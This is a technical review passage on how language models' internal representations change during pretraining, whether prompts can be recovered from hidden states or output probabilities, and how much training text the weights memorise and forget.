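Li and colleagues measure a checkpoint by running it on 15,000 passages of at most 512 tokens each from FineWeb, a collection of web text. For each passage, they keep one vector, the last layer's representation of the last token. The model predicts the next token from this vector, which can include information from the whole passage.

The 15,000 vectors form a cloud of points, and the covariance matrix describes its shape. For M vectors f₁ to f_M with an average of zero, the matrix is

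$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i f_i^{\top}$$

Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, ordered by how far the cloud stretches along them. The eigenvalue σᵢ is the variance along direction i. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives pᵢ, that direction's share of the variance. The effective rank, which the study calls RankMe, is

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

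If four directions share the variance equally, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 70 percent and the other three have 10 percent each, the entropy in the formula is 0.940 and the effective rank is 2.56. If all the variance lies along one direction, the effective rank is 1.

The study also fits a decay exponent, α, to the eigenvalues, which roughly follow a power law, σᵢ ∝ i^(−α). At α = 1 the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and at α = 2 it has a hundredth. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, an exact power law gives an effective rank of about 430 at α = 1 and about 5 at α = 2. A falling effective rank and a rising α therefore both mean the cloud is contracting onto fewer directions.

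The entropy here measures how variance is divided among directions. The calculation uses no labels for the text, so it cannot show whether the vectors vary with the current token, its context or anything else.

### Collapse, expansion and contraction

Li and colleagues report the same three phases in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. In the first phase, while the learning rate warms up to its peak, the representations quickly collapse onto a few dominant directions. After 1,000 steps, halfway through the warm-up, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 writes repetitive text with little relation to the prompt. Effective rank then grows two- to threefold in the second, "entropy-seeking" phase. It falls again in the third, "compression-seeking" phase, as variance concentrates along the leading directions. The loss falls almost steadily throughout.

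The phases also appear in the middle layers, and they do not depend on the number of passages, their length or the dataset. But the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 appears to expand and contract again late in its run, so contraction is not always the last stage.

Neither of the two phases that Conklin and colleagues describe corresponds to the initial collapse. This may be because the warm-up covers only about 8 billion of the model's 3.9 trillion tokens, or 0.2 percent of the run, which is easy to miss on a plot of the whole run.

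### What the models learn in each phase

To connect the phases with behaviour, Li and colleagues compared Pythia models with an ∞-gram model, a lookup method. The lookup predicts a token by finding the longest run of text leading up to it that also occurs in the training data, then counting what followed that text there. They used both methods to assign probabilities to the answers in TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. The lookup used four tokens or fewer of context in 72 percent of cases and more than eight in 1.3 percent. Agreement therefore measures how well a model has learned the statistics of short phrases.

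In five Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion weights, agreement rose until late in the expansion, then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and contraction. TriviaQA accuracy rose abruptly at about the time agreement stopped rising, and most of the gain came during contraction. The study concludes that models learn short phrases during expansion and learn to use longer contexts during contraction.

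Another possible explanation for the late rise on TriviaQA is that the model stored more facts in its weights. A model has to supply the answer itself, so it needs the relevant fact as well as an understanding of the question. If so, the weights were retaining more usable information from the training text while the representations contracted, and the contraction would not be a sign of example forgetting.

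Across the checkpoints of each run, SciQ accuracy tended to be higher when effective rank was lower. The correlations ranged from −0.64 to −0.89 for the Pythia models and was −0.62 for the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2. These figures are weak evidence that contraction improves a model. Accuracy also rose during expansion, so the sign of the correlation depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. Any quantity that declines through most of training would show a similar correlation. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

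Comparing separately trained models avoids part of this problem. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the best of their 108 small models often had an output matrix of high effective rank, but so did many of the poor ones. The geometry of the last layer's representations didn't explain the differences in performance either. They recommend comparing these measures only between models trained under matched settings.

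### A toy model of the contraction

Li and colleagues looked for the cause of the contraction in a model simple enough to analyse. One matrix turns each input into a representation, and a second matrix, W, turns the representation into a score for each class, where the classes stand for the possible next tokens. Gradient descent adjusts both matrices, using the same loss as a language model.

The singular values of a matrix measure its size along its main directions. If the representations and W start out suitably matched, their singular values stay equal in size. Writing s for a singular value, to keep it apart from the eigenvalues above, the equation for direction i is

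$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = \eta\, g_i\, s_i$$

Here η is the learning rate, and gᵢ measures how strongly the remaining prediction errors drive growth along that direction. A direction that is already large therefore tends to grow faster.

At first, the frequent classes produce most of the error, so the model separates them from one another. The representations then expand as its predictions for these classes become more confident, and effective rank rises. The model separates rare classes last. Because it has fewer dimensions than classes, it has no spare directions for them and encodes the new distinctions along directions it already uses. The largest direction then grows faster than the rest, and effective rank falls.

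The factor sᵢ in the equation can't produce this fall by itself. If gᵢ were the same in every direction, all directions would grow by the same percentage and keep their shares of the variance. The remaining errors must also push hardest along the leading direction.

The contraction disappeared when all classes were equally common, when there were nearly as many dimensions as classes, and when squared error replaced the original loss. Language models meet both the data and size conditions for the contraction, because a few tokens make up much of any text and the models use only a few thousand dimensions to represent a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens.

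This explanation does not need the random drift that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed. That is consistent with Saxe and colleagues' finding that tanh networks compress even when trained without random batches. But the explanation relies on the strong assumptions that the representation is a linear function of the input and that learning one example never affects the prediction for another, which Li and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

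In the toy model, the effective rank of the representations falls while the model is learning to tell rare classes apart. This result also gives little support to the idea that contraction is forgetting.

### Low variance and lost information

An experiment on SciQ tested where the useful information lies. Li and colleagues either removed the 10 or 50 directions with the most variance from the representations, or kept those directions and removed all the others. The table gives the accuracy of four of the six models:

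| Directions kept | Pythia 1B | Pythia 6.9B | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.838 | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.970 |
| All but the top 10 | 0.849 | 0.893 | 0.943 | 0.966 |
| All but the top 50 | 0.835 | 0.906 | 0.954 | 0.970 |
| Only the top 10 | 0.225 | 0.202 | 0.199 | 0.155 |
| Only the top 50 | 0.318 | 0.327 | 0.326 | 0.308 |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 scores lower than that with only its top 10 directions. This result alone isn't surprising, since 10 directions are about a quarter of one percent of the 4,096 available, and any other 10 might do equally badly. Removing the top 10 barely changes the score, which is more informative. The directions that dominate the variance contribute almost nothing needed for these questions that the other directions don't also provide.

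A fall in variance along the remaining directions is therefore a poor guide to what the model has forgotten. Suppose the representations vary equally along two directions, which gives an effective rank of 2. Dividing every coordinate along one of them by 10 cuts its variance by a factor of 100 and lowers the effective rank to 1.06. No information is lost, because the next layer's weights could multiply that coordinate by 10 and restore every vector exactly.

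In practice, small differences are easier to lose than large ones. Kulkarni and colleagues trained some 4-million-weight models with very little weight decay. The models' output matrices had extremely low effective rank, yet they predicted text well. Rounding the weights to fewer bits sharply reduced performance. A plausible explanation is that the models relied on small, low-variance differences that survived at full precision but not after rounding.

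The soft-entropy estimator has a similar weakness, because detail carried by a vector's small components barely changes its cosines with the reference directions.

### Post-training

Different kinds of post-training move effective rank in opposite directions. Li and colleagues tracked it through the three stages of post-training that the Allen Institute for AI used to make Tülu 3.1 from Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning on good responses and during direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of responses. It then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses problems with checkable answers. Conklin and colleagues, by contrast, report that post-training changes complexity very little.

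According to the study, DPO's loss has the same form as contrastive losses, which teach a model to tell matching examples from non-matching ones. Contrastive training also expanded the representations in earlier work on images, as the network learned more features that separate such examples.

The study associates the expansion under supervised fine-tuning with a better fit to the tuning data and less robustness to other data. To test this, the researchers took checkpoints of the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on conversations from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. With longer pretraining, loss on new examples from that dataset kept falling, but loss on AlpacaFarm, a different set of instructions, levelled off or rose slightly. They also fine-tuned a copy of each checkpoint on AlpacaFarm and had another language model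 compare the two versions' responses. The win rate of the Anthropic-tuned version fell from 14 to 9 percent as pretraining lengthened. The gap between the two versions had widened, so the choice of tuning data mattered more.

This experiment varies the length of pretraining, so it doesn't show that the expansion during fine-tuning causes the loss of robustness. The study gives the same warning about DPO without a comparable test.

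After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model was more likely than its predecessor to solve a problem from the American Mathematics Competitions at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in 256 attempts. This can happen if training makes a model more reliable on some problems while it stops finding rare solutions to others.

Suppose a model solves one problem in 5 percent of attempts and another in 1 percent, and training raises the first rate to 50 percent and lowers the second to zero. The average chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts rises from 35 to 50 percent, but within 256 attempts it falls from 96 to 50 percent because the model no longer solves the second problem. The change in effective rank is consistent with this narrowing, but results from one model and one set of problems can't show that contraction caused it.

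### When features appear

Effective rank measures how many directions a model uses but not what they represent. Ge and colleagues looked for features, which are directions in the representations that respond to a recognisable pattern such as a plural noun. They used a crosscoder, a small network that rebuilds a token's representations at many checkpoints from one shared list of features, with only a few active at a time. Each feature has a separate vector for each checkpoint, and the vector's length indicates the feature's strength there. A penalty pushes the length towards zero where the feature is not needed. To check this measure, they trained simple classifiers to detect the features at each checkpoint. The classifiers made fewer errors where the vectors were longer (average correlation −0.87).

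The study covers 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, and concentrates on one middle layer of each. Some features exist in the random starting network, weaken suddenly around step 128, recover, and then gradually fade. Most of the others begin to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, or after about 2 billion of the run's 300 billion tokens. Many features also change direction at this point, with their vectors before and after almost at right angles.

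In the 6.9-billion-weight model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Most features that recognise repeated sequences or depend on the wider context appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. When a language model rated the complexity of 100 features from the smaller Pythia model, the more complex features also tended to peak later. The correlation was only 0.31, so complexity explains about a tenth of the variation in timing.

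Ge and colleagues linked the features to behaviour by removing them. In "The teachers near the desk are", the verb must agree with "teachers", not the nearer noun "desk". Features for plural nouns formed before features that mark phrases such as "near the desk". Across this and two other tasks, removing a few dozen features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few dozen recovered it.

The loss falls quickly before most of these features exist. To find out what the models had learned by then, the researchers compared the models' predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. Early in training, the predictions came close to both. The researchers therefore divide pretraining into a statistical phase, in which the model learns these frequencies, and a feature-learning phase. They call this division "deeply consistent" with the fitting and compression phases of Shwartz-Ziv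 and Tishby. Conklin and colleagues cite the study as agreeing with their own pattern.

The phases in the two studies do not coincide. For the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia, the feature-learning phase begins less than 1 percent of the way into the run, but on the information plane the same model is still expanding late in training. Nearly all of Ge and colleagues' later phase therefore falls within Conklin and colleagues' earlier phase.

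A measure of how features share space also moves the wrong way for a compression phase. For feature i, with vector wᵢ at a given checkpoint, it is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others has a value of 1, and two equally strong features that share one direction have 1/2 each. The total over all features fell and then rose around the turning point. In the smaller model, it reached about 70 percent of the available dimensions. This looks more like the early collapse and expansion in effective rank than like fitting followed by compression.

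*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), another study of Pythia checkpoints, found a change closer to what the compression thesis predicts. After a few billion tokens, some features detected single word pieces, such as "-ists" in "elitists". Later features responded to whole groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, and this shift continued even after accuracy had levelled off. The model would lose detail if these categories replaced individual words, but other features may still encode the words. Ge and colleagues found that most features, once formed, persisted through much of the rest of training.

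### Where the measurements disagree

The methods examine different parts of each model and measure different things:

| | Soft entropy | Effective rank | Crosscoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | All tokens in a passage | The last token in a passage | Tokens throughout the text |
| Layers | Average over all layers | Last layer, with checks on others | Mainly one middle layer |
| Quantity | Information about nearby tokens | Spread of variance over directions | Strength of individual features |
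| Length of the vectors | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| OLMo 2 7B | Expands, then compresses | Collapses, expands, contracts, with later reversals | Not measured |
| OLMo 2 1B | Expands, then moves slowly away from the line | Collapses, expands, contracts | Not measured |
| Pythia 6.9B | Still expanding late in training | Collapses, expands, contracts | Most features begin to form around step 1,000 |

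For the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, soft entropy and effective rank both show expansion followed by some form of contraction. The two measures give different results for Pythia 6.9B and for small models. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of weights to compress its data, but Li and colleagues find contraction even in Pythia models with fewer than a billion weights. Any minimum size would therefore apply to complexity and not to effective rank.

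Both results for Pythia 6.9B could be correct. If a model begins to represent each token more uniformly across contexts, the variation within each token's group of representations shrinks, which can lower effective rank. If the groups stay equally far apart, the tokens also become easier to distinguish, which raises one-token complexity. One measure would then show contraction and the other expansion. The choice of tokens could also contribute to the difference, because the last token of a passage usually has a long context, while the average over all tokens includes many with short contexts.

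The disagreement over the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 may be smaller than it looks. In their fine-tuning experiment, Li and colleagues say the model's effective rank increases with longer pretraining, but effective rank correlates negatively with SciQ accuracy over the run. Effective rank must therefore rise during one part of the run and fall during another, which is close to the oscillation that Conklin and colleagues report.

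Researchers could separate these explanations by calculating soft entropy and effective rank from the same tokens and layers at every checkpoint, subtracting the average vector (centring) for both. If the two measures changed direction at the same time in each model, the disagreements would come from the choice of tokens, layers and centring. If they still diverged on Pythia 6.9B, a fall in effective rank could not count as independent evidence for a fall in complexity.

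## Whether the input is lost at all

Soft entropy, effective rank and crosscoder features describe how a model arranges its representations, but they do not test whether someone with the exact vectors could recover the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in principle this is almost always possible. The theorem is the strongest objection to the claim that models forget their input, because it implies that every detail of a prompt survives in the representations, whether or not it helps prediction.

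### Why different prompts get different vectors

A function is injective if it never maps two different inputs to the same output. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, which include OLMo 2 and most other language models. In these models, each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. For any two different prompts, the final representations at the last token differ with probability one over the random choice of starting weights, both before training and after any finite number of training steps.

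The proof takes two fixed prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their representations as a function of the weights θ:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

A collision is a choice of weights at which h is zero. If every component of the network is smooth enough, h is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume. For example, if a model had a single weight θ and represented one prompt by θ and another by θ², the two would collide only at θ = 0 and θ = 1. A weight drawn at random from a bell curve has zero probability of being exactly 0 or 1.

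One setting of the weights that separates the prompts is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, the network can pass on the last token and its position. If they differ only in earlier tokens, one attention head, a component that copies information between positions, can copy the first mismatched token to the last position.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that if a transformer's initial weights are drawn at random from a volume, a finite number of training steps has probability zero of producing a collision. Gradient steps can flatten the space of weights in general. With a single weight and a loss of θ²/2, for example, a step of size 1 moves every starting value to exactly 0. A transformer's training steps do not do this, because the factor by which a step stretches or shrinks small volumes is zero only on a set without volume.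 The randomly drawn weights therefore stay spread out after any finite number of steps. Since the number of possible prompts is also finite, the weights at which some pair of prompts collides still form a set without volume.

If X is the whole prompt, the exact I(X;Z) therefore equals H(X) at every checkpoint and cannot fall. Goldfeld and colleagues raised the same determinism problem for small networks. The injectivity result also applies to an untrained model, so we can't use it to tell what a model has learned.

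The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU because of its corner at zero. As stated, it covers plain gradient descent with step sizes below 1, on the full data or in batches, but developers usually train language models with a variant called Adam. It also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. A prompt of 4,000 tokens takes about 66,400 bits to specify, slightly more than the 65,536 bits in one vector of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2. There are more such prompts than vectors, so some prompts must share a vector. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and two meaningful ones may never share a vector, but this has to be tested.

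### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, computer code and a mixed collection called the Pile. They compared the last-token vectors of all five billion pairs in models from six families, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. No two vectors came within 0.000001 of each other, their threshold for a collision. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. (Another table in the same paper gives 1.274 for the last layer.)

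They then took the 10 prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For the 1-billion-weight Gemma 3, this produced 343 billion pairs, again without a collision.

Neither test concentrates on the hardest case, which is telling nearly identical prompts apart. Randomly chosen prompts differ in most of their words, and the second test compares only prompts with different last tokens, which are the tokens the vectors represent most directly. A more demanding test would compare long documents that differ only by one comma near the start.

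Models whose weights had been rounded to four or eight bits also produced no collisions. But rounding the weights is different from rounding the representations, which these models normally still compute at higher precision.

### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from the representations. It needs the model's weights and the vector at every position in one layer. To find the first token, it runs candidates through the model until one reproduces the first vector. It then keeps that token and finds each later token the same way. A 20-token prompt with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens takes at most a million trials, whereas testing whole prompts would take 50,000 to the power 20.

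SIPIT recovered every token of 100 such prompts from the smallest GPT-2 in an average of 28 seconds. Ten of the prompts were random sequences of tokens, so the algorithm did not depend on guessing plausible English. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from four-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tested a different search on the smallest GPT-2, with the same access to the weights and all positions. Their program adjusts an artificial input vector until the model's output matches the target, then tries the real tokens closest to it. With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, it recovered 66.9 percent of ten-token web prompts exactly. With 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5 percent. A faster setting recovered 35 percent on web text and 10 percent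 on Wikipedia.

Most errors involved common words such as "the" and "of", whose input vectors lie close together. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover. The errors were failures of the search, since SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts on which Słowikowski and Majewski compared the methods.

In all these experiments the vectors at every position are available, which makes the task easier because only one new token has to be recovered from each vector once the earlier tokens are known. The theorem guarantees that the last vector alone determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from it to future work.

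Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, tried this with trained decoders. He froze a language model, passed its last-token vector to a second network, and trained that network to reproduce the input, within a budget of about 24 hours on an H100 processor. The table gives the percentage of tokens recovered from web text by prompt length:

| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
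|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 34.8 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion weights | 35.7 | 12.7 | 6.6 | 5.6 |

Lack of space does not explain the low figures. When Badger trained small models to reproduce their input, one kind of network recovered 92 percent of 512 tokens from a single vector, and a transformer recovered 43 percent. Next-token training gives a model little reason to store the passage in one vector, because attention lets it use the vectors of all earlier tokens. A model can copy a long address from its prompt even if no single vector contains the address in readable form.

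Badger's results also give no sign that training discards the input. At 512 tokens, the decoder recovered 5.0 percent from his small transformer trained on next-token prediction and 4.7 percent from an untrained one. Recovery was about as poor without training, so the poor recovery after training is not evidence of forgetting. Readability could still have risen and then fallen during training, but Badger did not measure intermediate checkpoints.

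### What reaches the output

A model might carry surplus detail through its layers and drop it just before answering. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested this with three models that process both images and text. They showed each model artificial scenes of three to ten objects and asked for a one-word answer to whether a certain object was present. They then trained linear probes, which are classifiers that use a weighted sum of their inputs, to predict other facts about the scene. The probes used either the model's internal representations or the scores it gave to possible next tokens.

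The table below gives the results for LLaVA-7B, one of the three models. Its first three rows show accuracy, and the last shows the average error in the count.

| Fact about the scene | Baseline | Best internal layer | Top 2 scores | Top 70 or so | Top 500 or so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in question | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Its material | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
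| Its size | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Number of other objects | 2.00 | 0.66 | 1.78 | 1.17 | 0.87 |

Much of this detail is in the scores of tokens that hardly affect the answer, and almost none is in the top two scores, for "yes" and "no". Some questions named the object's colour, as in "blue sphere", but the probes could also predict, less accurately, attributes that the question left out. For photographs, a probe using about 330 of LLaVA's scores predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether the image contained a person, although the question was about something else.

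With enough scores, this is mathematically unavoidable. If h is the final representation and wᵢ is the row of output weights for token i, the model's probabilities satisfy

$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h$$

Each pair of probabilities gives one linear equation for h, so 4,097 probabilities are enough to recover the whole final vector of a model with 4,096 dimensions, provided that the equations are independent. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used this fact in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* to recover hidden prompts from probabilities alone. Their trained decoder exactly recovered 24 percent of instructions to Llama 2 Chat from a single step of output, and 51 percent from up to 64 steps. For coding prompts the figures were 3 and 60 percent, and for a set of conversations 1.5 and 13 percent. The later steps help partly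 because the model's reply may repeat the prompt, so the single-step figures are the better guide to how much of the prompt can be recovered from one representation.

Fedzechkina and colleagues' result is surprising because about 70 scores reveal so much about the image. These models keep more of the image than the yes-or-no answer requires, though a follow-up question might need the extra detail. The probes show that a decoder can extract this detail, but they don't establish that the model uses it. All three models were already trained, so they could have kept more extra detail earlier in training.

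### Surface wording

If a model discards incidental detail, sentences with the same meaning should have similar representations even when their wording differs. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider et al., 2026) tests this with sets of three sentences. For instance, "The dog chased the cat" means the same as "The cat was fleeing from the dog", but shares more words with "The cat chased the dog". A model passes if its representations of the two sentences with the same meaning are closer to each other than either is to that of the third.

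Versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 failed at every layer, although less often in the later ones. Instruction tuning helped in the later layers but did not eliminate the failures. Two models trained specifically to compare meanings were nearly perfect when the misleading sentence named a different person or place. They did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or the relation between two objects.

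The same bias affects BERTScore, a widely used measure that compares the representations of a summary and a reference. Rizwan and colleagues used a language model to generate texts that reused the wording without being valid summaries. These texts scored at least as high as the correct summary in 64 percent of cases.

Surface wording changes which sentences' vectors are closest here, so its effect is large, whereas injectivity requires only microscopic differences between vectors. This is evidence against the idea that models keep meaning and discard wording. It is weaker evidence against Conklin and colleagues' claim, because wording helps predict the next token. For example, a name or phrase that has just appeared is likely to appear again.

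### What a limited decoder can extract

The usual reply to the injectivity theorem is that a limited decoder can use only some of the distinctions that an exact map can preserve. Suppose two prompts are identical except that one has "colour" and the other has "color", and their vectors are 0.001 apart. A decoder with the exact vectors can always tell the prompts apart, which gives it 1 bit of information if they are equally likely. If the vectors have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the decoder guesses correctly only 52 percent of the time and gains about 0.002 bits. If the standard deviation is 0.0001, it makes fewer than one mistake in a million guesses.

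Rounding has a similar effect, because 1 and 1.001 become the same number in bfloat16, a common two-byte format. Nikolaou and colleagues' guarantee that SIPIT recovers the input holds only if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors that different tokens would produce there.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives this idea a general definition. For a permitted set of decoders V, the usable information about X in Z is

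$$I_V(Z \to X) = H_V(X) - H_V(X \mid Z)$$

Here H_V(X|Z) is the average number of bits by which the best permitted decoder falls short of predicting X with certainty from Z. H_V(X) is the same quantity for a decoder that does not see Z. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but almost none of it is usable without the key.

If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that two representations are then equally useful if each can be converted exactly into the other. Under the injectivity theorem, an unlimited decoder would therefore find as much information about the prompt in a random network as in a trained one. Checkpoints differ in usable information only when the decoder is limited.

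SIPIT can recover every token while Badger's decoder recovers one in twenty, but the results are compatible because the two methods have different resources. SIPIT has the model itself, all the vectors and many attempts at each token, while Badger's decoder has one vector and a fixed training budget.

### Compression as a change in resolution

The remaining, narrower claim is that as pretraining proceeds, a decoder with a fixed, limited resolution can extract less about the recent input but still about as much about what comes next. The injectivity theorem does not rule this out, and Conklin and colleagues' coarse estimator can detect this kind of change.

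The restated claim depends on the choice of decoder, and it no longer means that a model retains only relevant information. Rizwan and colleagues found that linear probes had the most trouble identifying tokens in the middle layers, but shared wording also misled comparisons by distance most often there. The method therefore determined whether surface detail appeared to have faded or to dominate. The middle layers also did poorly on tests of meaning, so representations do not necessarily become more abstract when surface detail becomes harder to extract.

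The information bottleneck also loses some of its guarantees when information is measured as usable information. Processing cannot add mutual information, but it can add usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this does not violate the data-processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. A later layer can therefore contain more usable information about the input than an earlier one, so usable information need not fall steadily from layer to layer as Tishby and Zaslavsky described. If complexity and expressivity are both defined as usable information, the bottleneck bound also needs a new proof.

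The narrower claim can still help explain generalisation, but only through how a model arranges its inputs, as in the library that shelves its books by subject. It does not guarantee privacy, since a better decoder may recover what a weaker one misses. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits a model's representations is in effect handling the user's text. They contrast this with a 2024 paper by the Hamburg data protection commissioner, which argued that a model's weights are not personal data because training turns the text into abstract mathematical form. The commissioner's argument is about whether the weights retain the training examples, which the injectivity theorem does not address.

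## How the weights forget training examples

Unlike the representations, the weights lack the capacity to store all the text they are trained on. Researchers have measured how much the weights can store and how quickly they forget particular texts, and have tested whether forgotten texts can be recovered.

### How much the weights can hold

A model can often produce a training text that it has not stored. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a text that contains the 31-digit value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that can do arithmetic may give the right answer without having memorised it. To leave out such general knowledge, they compare the trained model, θ̂, with a reference model, θ, which stands for what anyone could know about the data in general. The trained model's memory of a text x is the number of bits it saves over the reference:

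$$\text{mem}(x) = -\log_2 p(x\mid\theta) + \log_2 \max\{p(x\mid\hat\theta),\; p(x\mid\theta)\}$$

The first term is the length of the code that an arithmetic coder produces with the reference model. The second term, which is subtracted from the first, is the code length with whichever of the two models gives the shorter code. If a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 50 bits. If it takes 230 bits with the trained model, the number of memorised bits is zero.

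Morris and colleagues measured the most a model can memorise by training small GPT-2-style models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 6.86 million weights can hold about 36,000 of these sequences. Storing each weight in four bytes instead of two raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorisation.

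This figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran the same kind of experiment with its own transformers and found about 0.8 bits per weight. An earlier study of stored facts, which Morris and colleagues cite, estimated 2 bits per weight. Each number is the most that one training procedure achieved, so a better procedure might store more.

At 3.6 bits per weight, 7 billion weights hold about 25 billion bits, or 3.2 gigabytes. The 3.90 trillion tokens of OLMo 2 7B's pretraining text, compressed as well as Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia, would take up about 15 trillion bits (3.8 bits per token), roughly 590 times what the weights can hold. The model could store one page in 590 word for word and nothing specific about the rest, or about 6 bits of every 1,000-token page, or something in between. At 0.8 bits per weight, the text would be more than 2,600 times the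 model's capacity. This estimate is rough because the 3.6 figure comes from models at least 350 times smaller than this one, but no plausible correction would make the text fit.

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment on web text with all duplicates removed. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. Predictions on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. Past that point, the amount memorised about each text also fell. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each text separately has to store what the texts have in common.

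This is the closest experimental support for the idea that forgetting examples helps a model generalise, but it isn't conclusive. A larger dataset also contains more patterns to learn, which would improve predictions even in a model with unlimited capacity. The stronger evidence is that, in models of different sizes, the improvement began when the dataset size was near the model's estimated capacity.

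Models trained on the largest datasets could still complete a few training sequences, but no more often than sequences they had never seen. Completing a text correctly therefore does not prove that a model has memorised it.

### Tracking a single text

Capacity limits how much a model can store but doesn't determine which texts it keeps. To study which texts are kept, researchers either insert new texts into training or pick texts already in the training data, then test the model at successive checkpoints. Inserted texts give clearer evidence because researchers can decide at random which texts to include and how often. When a model remembers a text from its ordinary training data, the cause could be repetition or that the text is easy to predict.

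The result also depends on the test. The most sensitive test measures the probability the model gives to the text. Another measures the share of the text's tokens that the model ranks first. The strictest common test is verbatim recall, in which the model must reproduce the next 32 tokens from the previous 32, always taking its most probable token. A model that gets each token right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, passes this test only 19 percent of the time.

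Averages can hide forgetting too. In *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained the small model GPT-2 on about 13 billion tokens from the Pile and then on about 49 billion from another collection, SlimPajama. The model's average predictions on the Pile kept improving during the second stage. They also tested it on passages about people and things common in the Pile but rare in SlimPajama. Its ability to recall these names and the text that followed them dropped sharply at the switch and recovered slowly. Most tokens are common words, and the model's progress on these outweighed its losses on the names. The names were chosen because they were rare in SlimPajama, so the test doesn't show how much a model forgets when the data stay the same.

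### How fast new texts fade

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) published the first detailed forgetting curves for language models in *Memorization Without Overfitting*. They trained models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, mostly on repeated passes through about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. To measure forgetting, they paused training, showed the model a batch of unseen text once, and resumed. The share of the batch's tokens that were the model's top prediction fell quickly, then more and more slowly, and appeared to approach a floor, which they called the forgetting baseline. Larger models had higher baselines. Showing the batch at the 14th, 39th or 63rd pass through the data made almost no difference.

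Tirumala and colleagues concluded that larger models forget less. But their measure includes tokens that the model could have predicted without seeing the batch. A larger model correctly predicts more tokens of any text, so it would have a higher baseline even if it had forgotten the batch completely. Part of the baseline seems to be memory, since showing the batch several times in a row raised it by about one percentage point. Comparing each model with a copy that never saw the batch would show how large this part is.

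*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* tracked individual facts in a setting closer to real pretraining. The researchers added 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, to the training data of an earlier 7-billion-weight OLMo and measured the probability of key phrases after every step. Each exposure raised the probability, which then declined until the next one. A model learned a fact by accumulating these gains faster than it lost them.

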